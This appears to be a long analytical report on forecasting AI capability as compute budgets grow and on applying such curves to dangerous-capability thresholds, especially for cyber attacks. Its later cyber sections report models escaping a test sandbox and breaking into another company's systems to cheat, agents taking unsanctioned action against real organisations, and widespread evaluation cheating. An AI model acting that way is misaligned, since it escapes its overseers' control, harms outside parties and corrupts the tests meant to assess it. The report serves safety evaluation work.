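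Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. A single run of a leading model through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 before caching discounts.

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers also now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so more funding wouldn't let them run larger tests.

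The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars per year. It adds that any given capability soon becomes much cheaper to run. Projected performance at a very large budget is therefore also a rough guide to what ordinary users may be able to afford later.

### Extending the curve with a formula

The simplest projection extends the straight line on the logarithmic axis, s = a + b·log₁₀ t, assuming its slope stays the same. The table shows such projections from the line through each invented model's scores at 0.5 and 5 million tokens.

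| | Score at 0.5 million | Score at 5 million | Line at 50 million | Measured at 50 million | Line at 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 130% |

A's line is 20 points too high because A had stopped improving. B's line is exactly right at 50 million tokens but gives an impossible score at 500 million.

A saturating curve avoids impossible scores. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study of agents that work on a task for 12 hours or more, uses

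S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. The same formula works with tokens in place of time. Fitted to B's three measured scores, it has a ceiling of 100% and predicts 99% at 500 million tokens.

The formula follows from a simple model of progress. Suppose a task's score comes from many parts, and finishing one part makes others easier. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to do. If *x* is the share of the attainable score reached so far, this suggests

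dx/d(log t) = β·x(1 − x),

and solving the equation gives the S-shaped curve. The logarithm assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

The ceiling, S_max, is hard to estimate from only the first part of the rise. When *t* is far below the midpoint, t_mid, the formula is close to S_max·(t/t_mid)^β, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint gives almost the same curve as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

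Another method predicts the score from human task time. If a task that takes a human time *h* needs about c ≈ a·hᵇ tokens, a budget of *B* tokens covers tasks of up to (B/a)^(1/b) in human time, and the predicted score is the share of tasks no longer than that. The cyber results showed that this prediction is too optimistic. The power law is more useful for identifying budgets so small that failure is only weak evidence of inability. AISI still lists estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

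### Long runs that slow down

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an early slope can be trusted. They gave four agents 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program, and ran five sessions of 100 million tokens on each. Because scores on different problems have different units, the researchers compared results in pairs and converted the wins to Elo, the chess rating system. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

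Independent attempts give a standard for comparison. Suppose one side keeps the best of *n* attempts and the other keeps the best of *m*. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds are *n* to *m*, and the first side leads by

400·log₁₀(n/m)

points. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the problem, as long as ties don't occur.

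Several agents exceeded this rate at small budgets, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it in the pooled results. They were still improving, though extending a line through their early gains would have overestimated their performance at larger budgets.

The projection also depends on how the agent would divide the larger budget across sessions. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, one continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The shortest sessions scored lowest in both experiments, but neither result supports a general rule for or against splitting.

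### Setting bounds with unfinished attempts

Some of the uncertainty can be bounded without choosing a curve. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, divide answers to mathematics questions into those that are correct by budget *t*, those that are wrong by then and those still unfinished. The three probabilities add up to one:

F_correct(t) + F_wrong(t) + U(t) = 1.

Their model estimates all three at any budget up to the generation limit *L*, but not beyond it. If a finished answer is final, though, the success rate at any larger budget must lie between F_correct(L) and F_correct(L) + U(L).

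The same reasoning applies to the attempts in McFadyen and colleagues' log that ran out of budget. With feedback, a larger budget could have raised the success rate under that protocol by at most 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.2 points on TerminalBench. The rate might rise more if models could continue after repeating an answer. Model A's four failures were all unfinished attempts, so the bounds on its success rate are 60% and 100%, which are too far apart to give a useful forecast.

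### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

A tester can also project the benefit of more attempts. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. When *p* is 10%, this chance is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.003% after a hundred.

Whole benchmarks often improve much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that

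−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of *k* instead of exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks 10% of the time, a quarter of them 1% of the time, an eighth of them 0.1% of the time, and so on. The expected share still unsolved is 65% after 10 attempts at each task, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially, because the easier tasks are solved early and the harder ones remain.

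A power law with exponent *b* appears when the density of success probabilities *p* near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts that ask models for harmful content. One model, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law on the harmful prompts. Every prompt had worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average improvement.

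This makes small samples unreliable. In the example above, a quarter of the tasks have a success rate of 0.1% or less. A tester who makes 100 attempts at a task with a 0.1% success rate will see no successes about 90% of the time, and so can't distinguish it from an impossible task. Yet these very hard tasks account for most of the improvement between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, deal with this by modelling the spread of success probabilities as a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose its parameters α and β to fit the number of successes and attempts on every task. The forecast is then

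pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. A task with no successes still counts as evidence about the hard end of the distribution, but the formula can't tell whether some tasks are truly impossible.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts, using records of 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth. In one comparison, each forecast used 10,000 attempts across all problems, or roughly 80 per problem. The usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and *k*, did worst and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. An earlier method based on a distribution of success rates consistently underestimated pass@k at large *k*. Their method was the most accurate overall, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

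ByteDance's team tested the saturating curve on five models and 134 tasks. They fitted it to each model's average scores from the first 6.5 hours and predicted the scores up to hour 12. The root-mean-square error was below 1 point out of 100 for every model. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the time less than doubled and scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points after hour 6. A straight line in log time through the published scores at hours 4 and 6 would have come within 1.5 points of every 12-hour score.

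The saturating curve's advantage is clearer when fitting known scores over periods of up to 72 hours, where its typical error is 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for the straight line. The fit is this close only for averages over many tasks.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, attempted a much longer step. They asked how likely the most successful of 90,000 prompts would be to draw dangerous instructions from a model, based on a sample of only 900. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful reply. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that

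−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c + d·log n,

so they fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extended it.

With a hundredfold step, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of tests of the most successful prompt, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole sample. In a safety test, the direction of the error matters as much as its size, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

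*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran a related test with training compute instead of inference compute, predicting a model's pass rates from those of models trained with less compute. For pass@1 and pass@100, the predictions were reliable when the largest of those models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. For pass@10,000, the largest had to use at least about a thirtieth.

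### What breaks a projection

The most obvious danger is that performance plateaus just past the tested range, and a rising curve doesn't rule this out. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found plateaus in longer runs across ten leading models. Parallel attempts were limited instead by selection, because agents often produced a right answer without choosing it as their final one. A pass@k forecast would therefore overstate how often their final answers are right.

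If performance jumps beyond the tested budget, extrapolation will underestimate it. A formula fitted to completions of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, at budgets below 30 million tokens would have predicted no completions at any budget. Recording partial progress helps because it can show an agent getting closer before it first finishes. McFadyen and colleagues do this by scoring the exercise on 32 milestones.

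Partial scores can jump too. In one *EdgeBench* run, an agent reconstructed a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, when the agent found the main source of its remaining error. A forecast made at hour 4 could hardly have included this jump.

Heavy-tailed costs, which Gomes and Selman found in SAT solvers, make averages and projections from long attempts unreliable. In a heavy tail, the chance that a run needs more than *t* falls only as a power of *t*:

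P(T > t) ≈ C·t^(−α).

If α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the measured average keeps growing as the tester raises the limit.

Restarting an agent can greatly reduce its chance of failure within a given budget. Suppose the probability that an agent needs more than *t* million tokens on a task is 1/√t, for *t* of at least 1. A single attempt then has a 50% chance of succeeding within 4 million tokens, but still has a 10% chance of being unfinished after 100 million. A user who starts afresh every 4 million tokens gets 25 tries for the same 100 million, and the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 34 million. Restarts remove the tail here because it comes from unlucky runs. They can't remove a power law that comes from hard tasks, since the *k* attempts in pass@k are already fresh starts.

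That calculation is wrong if attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose 30% of the computers in a test have a certain flaw, and an agent breaks into a flawed one in a third of its attempts but never into the others. Its overall success rate is 10%. If the tester treats that as the chance of success on every computer, the agent should have a 99.5% chance of breaking into any given computer at least once in 50 attempts. But it can only break into the 30% with the flaw, however many attempts it makes. A missing tool or a consistent refusal has the same effect. Testers should estimate success rates task by task and check some of the failed attempts for a common cause.

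### Choosing where to spend attempts

The most informative attempts depend on what the tester wants to know. For the average score at the current budget, the noisiest tasks are those the agent solves about half the time. For a forecast of pass@k at large *k*, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). To forecast pass@1,000, a tester should therefore concentrate on tasks that the agent solves about once in 2,000 attempts, and spend almost nothing on those it solves half the time.

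Nobody knows *p* in advance, so the procedure gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. In a simulation where half the tasks were easy and half were impossible, spreading attempts evenly made the forecasts too high, because the method couldn't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks corrected the forecasts much sooner.

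AISI's free tool optstop addresses the other question, how well a model does under the current protocol. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, for single tasks and for groups of tasks, and stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. A statistical model shares information between tasks, so those that stop early don't distort the total. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the tool requires more data, because a safety test may be meant to detect a single rare success.

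Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool on an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. In nine settings, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned 2,000 attempts and reached equivalent conclusions. The possible savings are smaller when an evaluation plans only three attempts per task. A cautious tester can first apply the tool to finished results, or run it alongside a full evaluation and log what it would have stopped.

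Those tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond rather than long agent tasks. Even a precise score at one budget can be a poor predictor of the score at the next.

A tester can estimate performance at larger budgets by continuing a random sample of the unsolved attempts, as described earlier. Suppose 500 attempts run to 5 million tokens and 200 succeed. Continuing all 300 unsolved attempts to 50 million tokens could take up to 13.5 billion more tokens, while continuing a random 30 would take at most 1.35 billion. If six of those 30 succeed, the estimated score at 50 million tokens is 52%, with a standard error from the sampling of about 4 points. This estimate is less precise than a full test, but it uses measured results and doesn't depend on an extrapolation formula.

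### Reporting a projection

A report should accompany any projection with the range of budgets tested, the formula, an uncertainty interval and the result of a check on held-out budgets. To run the check, the tester fits the formula only to scores at the smaller budgets and compares its forecast with the scores measured at the larger ones. The tester should choose the formula before the check, because trying five and reporting only the one that passed would make it look more reliable than it is.

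For model B, the report might contain the following:

| Item | Model B |
|---|---|
| Tested range | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt, ten tasks, one attempt each |
| Formula | Saturating curve with a ceiling fixed at 100% |
| Held-out check | Fitted at 0.5 and 5 million tokens, it predicted 90% at 50 million; the measured score was 90% |
| Projection | 99% at 500 million tokens |
| 95% interval | 55% to 100% |

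The interval is wide because ten tasks are a small sample of tasks of the same kind. It runs from the lower limit for nine successes in ten to the upper limit for ten in ten, because B might or might not solve task 10, the only one it hasn't solved yet. With more tasks, the tester can compute the interval by bootstrapping, refitting the curve to each resample. That interval doesn't account for the risk that the formula is wrong, so the tester should also report the prediction from a second plausible formula.

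The check on B covered a tenfold increase, so it gives some support for extrapolating another tenfold but very little for extrapolating a thousandfold. A $10 million attack would have 100,000 times the budget of Brown's $100 evaluation. The largest steps in the published tests were around a thousandfold, and they increased the number of prompts or attempts, not the length of a single attempt.

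## What the curves change in dangerous-capability evaluations

A safety policy requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A capability curve can provide that answer only if the policy specifies which point on the curve to use.

### Stating a threshold that a test can decide

OpenAI's cyber threshold doesn't specify such a point. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. The definition describes the targets but sets no success rate, number of attempts or budget. Taken literally, it covers a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, even though hardly any attacker could afford that many. And a tester who stops every attempt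 at $20 could conclude that a much more capable model falls short of the threshold.

A test can settle the question once the threshold specifies a success probability, a set of tasks, and a cost that a particular kind of attacker could bear. If *B* is the most this attacker can spend on a task and *p** is the required probability, the model crosses the threshold when

S(B) ≥ p*.

AISI reports its cyber time horizon in nearly this form. The measure, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, includes a reliability of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but does not specify the attacker.

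The kind of attacker matters because a novice, a criminal group and a state start with very different expertise, equipment and access. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm than the actor's existing tools do.

Suppose the ten invented tasks were hacking exercises, with model A again priced at $15 per million tokens and model B at $3. The attackers' budgets below are also invented.

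| Attacker | Can spend per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $5 | 30% | 30% |
| Criminal group | $100 | 60% | 80% |
| State | $10,000 | at least 60% | at least 90% |

With a threshold of 80%, B crosses it for the criminal group but A doesn't. A state can afford everything the criminal group can, so B also crosses it for the state, even though nobody tested B beyond $150 per task. Whether A crosses it for the state is unknown because A's four failed attempts stopped at $750.

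Ten tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, because eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The policy must therefore also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI chose caution with GPT-6 Astra and announced before the release that it could not rule out the Critical level.

The success probability also needs a rule about repeated attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. But an attacker with 50 million tokens could also make 25 attempts of 2 million each. The attacker's average success rate would be anywhere from 5%, if the model always solves one task in twenty and never the others, to 72%, if every task is equally hard.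 The policy should therefore let testers divide the budget however works best, as an attacker would.

### Why a success settles more than a failure

Because a capability curve can't fall as the budget grows, a model that reaches *p** at any budget up to *B* has crossed the threshold, and testing at larger budgets is unnecessary. If it falls short at a budget below *B*, it might still reach *p** by *B*, and a curve that is still rising suggests that more compute would help. A failure is evidence of safety only if the tester used as much compute as the attacker could, and even then a better scaffold might have succeeded.

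GPT-6 Astra's failure against fully hardened targets in one evaluation did not prove that hardened networks were safe from it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. In a later test, which AISI published in December 2026, the same model broke into a hardened company network in every completed run. The two results don't contradict each other, since the targets were different and the budgets may have been too.

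Testers should also read the record of a successful attempt before counting it toward the threshold, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Breaking out to steal the answers shows hacking ability, but not the ability that the task was meant to measure. AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

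To rule out with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a task at least 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts that all fail. At a limit of $1,000 per attempt, those attempts cost up to $59,000. To cover attackers who can spend millions, a policy has to be based on projections or on the assumption that the model can do the task.

### What longer cyber tests found

High cost is a much weaker objection to these evaluations when the attacker has a modest budget. AISI let agents use 50 million tokens per attempt, and attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular instead allowed 1,000 turns. Its average cost was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most of the harder ones, though a few approached $100. At AISI's average cost, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,600 per model.

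AISI and Irregular used part of their private task collections to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. Many of the earlier models soon stopped improving with extra compute because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. The newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times those common in the field. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

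AISI warns that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, so the estimate that about 8% of tasks were solved only above 10 million tokens is rough. It also cites METR results suggesting that such gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token limit by plotting the cost per success at different limits. The cost is high when the limit is so low that almost no attempts succeed. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They propose setting the limit near the point where the cost is lowest, to get a good estimate of capability without overspending.

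That budget is a good guide to what an efficient attacker would do, but results at that budget can badly understate what the model can do. Model B uses the fewest tokens per success at a limit of 0.6 million tokens, where it solves 20% of the tasks and uses 5.8 million tokens for two successes, or 2.9 million each. At a limit of 50 million tokens, it solves 90% of the tasks and uses 15 million tokens per success. AISI and Irregular reduce this problem by plotting only difficult tasks, since easy ones move the lowest point of the curve toward smaller budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end of the curve shows what rich attackers could achieve, and the low end shows what is open to poor ones.

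Longer tests give an agent more time to find a way out of the test environment, a risk that short tests mostly avoid. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Secure test environments also add costs that token prices don't include.

### The December 2026 result

AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, is Zero Energy, which models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path that nobody had planted,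 according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both newer models.

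A median cost is the budget at which half the runs have succeeded, which is one point on the capability curve. If AISI had stopped each run at $100, Brown's upper figure for a typical safety evaluation, and the models had worked the same way under that lower limit, it would have recorded at most six successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and at most five in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. At a low enough limit, both models' results would have looked the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

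Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, 12 straight successes would happen only about 5% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how many other networks would be compromised. For a threshold about "many" hardened systems, testing 12 different networks once each would be more informative, though AISI would need years to build them at five months each.

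The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to block, though it didn't give them login credentials. But the network had no internet connection, so the models couldn't look anything up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show what users of the public service could do. It is closer to what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards.

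The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If a security team had reliably removed the intruder within five hours, none of the 12 runs would have succeeded. A test with defenders therefore needs a curve over hours as well as one over dollars. Irregular's figures also suggest that avoiding detection remains hard for these models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on evasion challenges rose only from 51% to 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

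Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in their RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that relevant tests probably need active defenders now that simpler settings are too easy for current models. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A threshold that mentions defended targets should therefore describe the defence as carefully as the attacker's budget.

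### Laws that count training compute

Ord lists three rules that use training compute, rather than ability tests, as a first filter for models that need attention. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models above 10²⁶. California's AI safety law combines compute and revenue thresholds to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements.

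None of these figures includes the compute used to run the model. Ord cites a 2023 estimate that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's figure. A user who runs it with ten times the usual compute per task might get the performance of a model trained with between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the upper end, the model performs like one that the EU's rule would cover.

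This substitution has limits. In the work that Ord cites, the gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten. Training compute also has a practical advantage, because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. A training-compute threshold can't replace a capability test, but it can still determine which models need one, if the legislator sets it low enough to allow for users who run the model with a lot of inference compute.

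Ord's analysis also shows why a single compute budget won't suit evaluations of every harm. If a model performs well only with a lot of inference compute, a thief still has to pay for that compute, which makes theft less attractive to someone who wants to run the model on a large scale. But someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a dangerous weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each, and inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough to provide them.

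For harms that depend on many successes, such as mass break-ins, the relevant budget is the cost per success. A group with $100,000 could pay for almost 600 runs at Zero Energy's median price of $168. For a harm that needs only one success, the relevant budget is everything the attacker has, so the tester should look at the score for a single $100,000 effort.

### How falling prices bring a capability within reach

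A threshold in dollars also needs a date, because the same ability gets cheaper. Let *C* be what a capability costs today, *B* what the attacker can spend, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the capability costs C/rᵗ, so the attacker can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln r

years. If costs fall fivefold a year, a capability that costs $10,000 today comes within reach of someone with $1,000 in about 1.4 years, or 17 months. If they only halve each year, it takes 3.3 years, and if they fall tenfold, one year.

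Falling prices also raise the success rate that a fixed budget can buy. In AISI's example, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If prices fell fivefold each year, someone who can afford 2 million tokens today could afford 10 million in a year and 50 million in two. If each fivefold increase in tokens adds equally to the success rate, as AISI's log-linear pattern implies, this person's success rate would rise from 5% to 17.5% and then to 30%, with no improvement in the model.

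AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some measured costs for comparison. AISI matched two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with older closed models of similar ability on short cyber tasks. It then compared the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The last row of the table uses the median costs from Zero Energy.

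| Older and newer model | Months apart | Older cost | Newer cost | Measured fall | Fall at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 | 4 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 times | 2.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | about 2 | $429 | $168 | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

All three falls are faster than fivefold a year, so 17 months may be too long an estimate. But they differ too much to establish a general rate. Extending the DeepSeek comparison over a full year would give a roughly 9,000-fold fall, which is too unreliable for planning. The first two rows also compare different companies' list prices, and a company may price a model low to win customers. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

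Tasks that both models solve every time are likely to be among the easier ones. On The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated attack on a company network, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh of 32 steps with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at the eleventh. An attacker could use these models to do short hacking tasks for much less money, but not yet to carry out the whole attack.

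A tester can allow for falling costs by testing beyond the attacker's present budget. For a result to remain valid for *T* years, the tester should test up to B·rᵀ, where B is the present budget and r is the factor by which costs fall each year. If costs fall fivefold a year and the next review is in one year, the limit for an attacker with $1,000 is $5,000. This margin matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Their developers should therefore use the cost expected years after release. The developer of a closed model can retest it, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it when it becomes cheap enough to be dangerous.

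AISI estimates that recent open models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate doesn't seem to depend much on the token budget. AISI compared the models at 2.5 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed model at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks. When a closed model first crosses a threshold at a price that only states can pay, defenders may therefore have less than a year before an open model offers a similar ability without safeguards, perhaps at a lower price.

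### Where tokens are not the bottleneck

In biology, a capability curve can cover only part of the route to harm. CSIS points out that a model can give laboratory advice but can't supply materials, equipment or practical skill. It cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet. But a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing several stages. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than current ones, so its result may not hold for today's models.

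The chance of overall success is roughly

P(good plan) × P(carrying it out, given a good plan).

More inference compute mainly raises the first factor. Suppose that factor doubles from 50% to 100%. Overall success then rises from 1% to 2% for a novice who could carry out a good plan 2% of the time, and from 40% to 80% for a well-equipped laboratory that could carry it out 80% of the time. The objection that tokens aren't the bottleneck is therefore correct for the novice but much weaker for the laboratory.

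A biological threshold should specify a total budget that covers materials, equipment, people's time and inference compute. A test of written answers can show whether the model's advice still improves with more compute. Only a trial with people can show whether better advice leads to better results. In that trial, the tester should record both the participants' hours and the model's tokens.

### What to publish, and who chooses it

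Attackers could use a published curve to decide how much to spend. The cost per success would help them most, since it shows when to abandon an attempt. But an attacker who plans to spend $100,000 can learn much the same from a $1,000 trial on the intended kind of target, which is more relevant than AISI's private tasks. Defenders have fewer ways to find out what an attack on their network would cost. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditing, without instructions that would enable misuse. A success rate with its budget contains no such instructions. Detailed costs for particular kinds of attack are more sensitive, and developers could reserve them for auditors.

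Another worry is that, with more numbers to choose from, a company could report whichever budget, unit or scaffold keeps its model below the threshold. Model B solves 60% of the tasks at 10 million tokens and 90% at 50 million, and a company could honestly report either figure. But a company that publishes a single score has already made this choice, and if it doesn't state the limit, nobody can see what it chose. AISI says some organisations now report their token, turn, cost and time limits, but not consistently.

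The policy can remove most of this freedom by fixing the tasks, budget, unit and success probability before the test. The developer should then publish the result and the slope of the curve at that budget, so readers can see whether a slightly larger budget would have changed the verdict.

A developer can bring a model below a threshold set in dollars by raising the model's price. At $3 per million tokens, model B solves 80% of the tasks within the criminal group's $100 budget and crosses the threshold. If its developer raised the price to $6, B would solve only 70% within that budget and fall below the threshold. The higher price might deter criminals who pay for access, but not those who steal the model and run it on their own computers. A policy should therefore also set a limit in tokens, or calculate the cost from the hardware needed to run the model.

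## What the curves change in claims of AI progress

A claim of progress compares at least two models. If the tester gave the newer model a larger compute budget, the difference in their scores reflects both the change of model and the extra compute.

### Separating the model from the budget

Take an invented pair of models, unrelated to A and B, each tested at two budgets:

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
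|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 43% | 60% |

A developer who reports the old model's score at 1 million tokens and the new model's score at 10 million announces a rise from 40% to 60%. Most of those 20 points come from the budget, but the exact split depends on the order of subtraction. Changing the model first gives

(43 − 40) + (60 − 43) = 3 points for the model + 17 for the budget,

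and changing the budget first gives

(60 − 55) + (55 − 40) = 5 points for the model + 15 for the budget.

The answers differ by 2 points because the new model gains 17 points from the larger budget and the old one gains only 15. Those 2 points appear only when both the model and the budget change, so they can't be attributed to either alone. Averaging over the two orders, a rule known in game theory as the Shapley value, gives 4 points to the model and 16 to the budget. This is only a convention for dividing the 2 points, and a developer who publishes all four scores doesn't need it.

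A gain of a few points can still save a lot of compute. If each curve is a straight line between its two scores, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, the old model needs about 1.6 million tokens to reach 43%, and the new one needs 1 million. To reach 55%, the old model needs 10 million and the new one about 5 million. So the developer could fairly say that the new model reaches the same score with 37% to 49% fewer tokens.

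The four scores require only two sets of attempts, one per model, each with a budget of 10 million tokens, because the log records which tasks each model had solved by 1 million. The gain from the larger budget is also easier to measure than the gain from the new model. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, the old model's 15-point gain comes from 15 tasks that it solved after 1 million tokens in the same attempts. The new model's 3-point lead comes from comparing separate attempts, so it could easily be due to chance.

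### Old solvers on new computers

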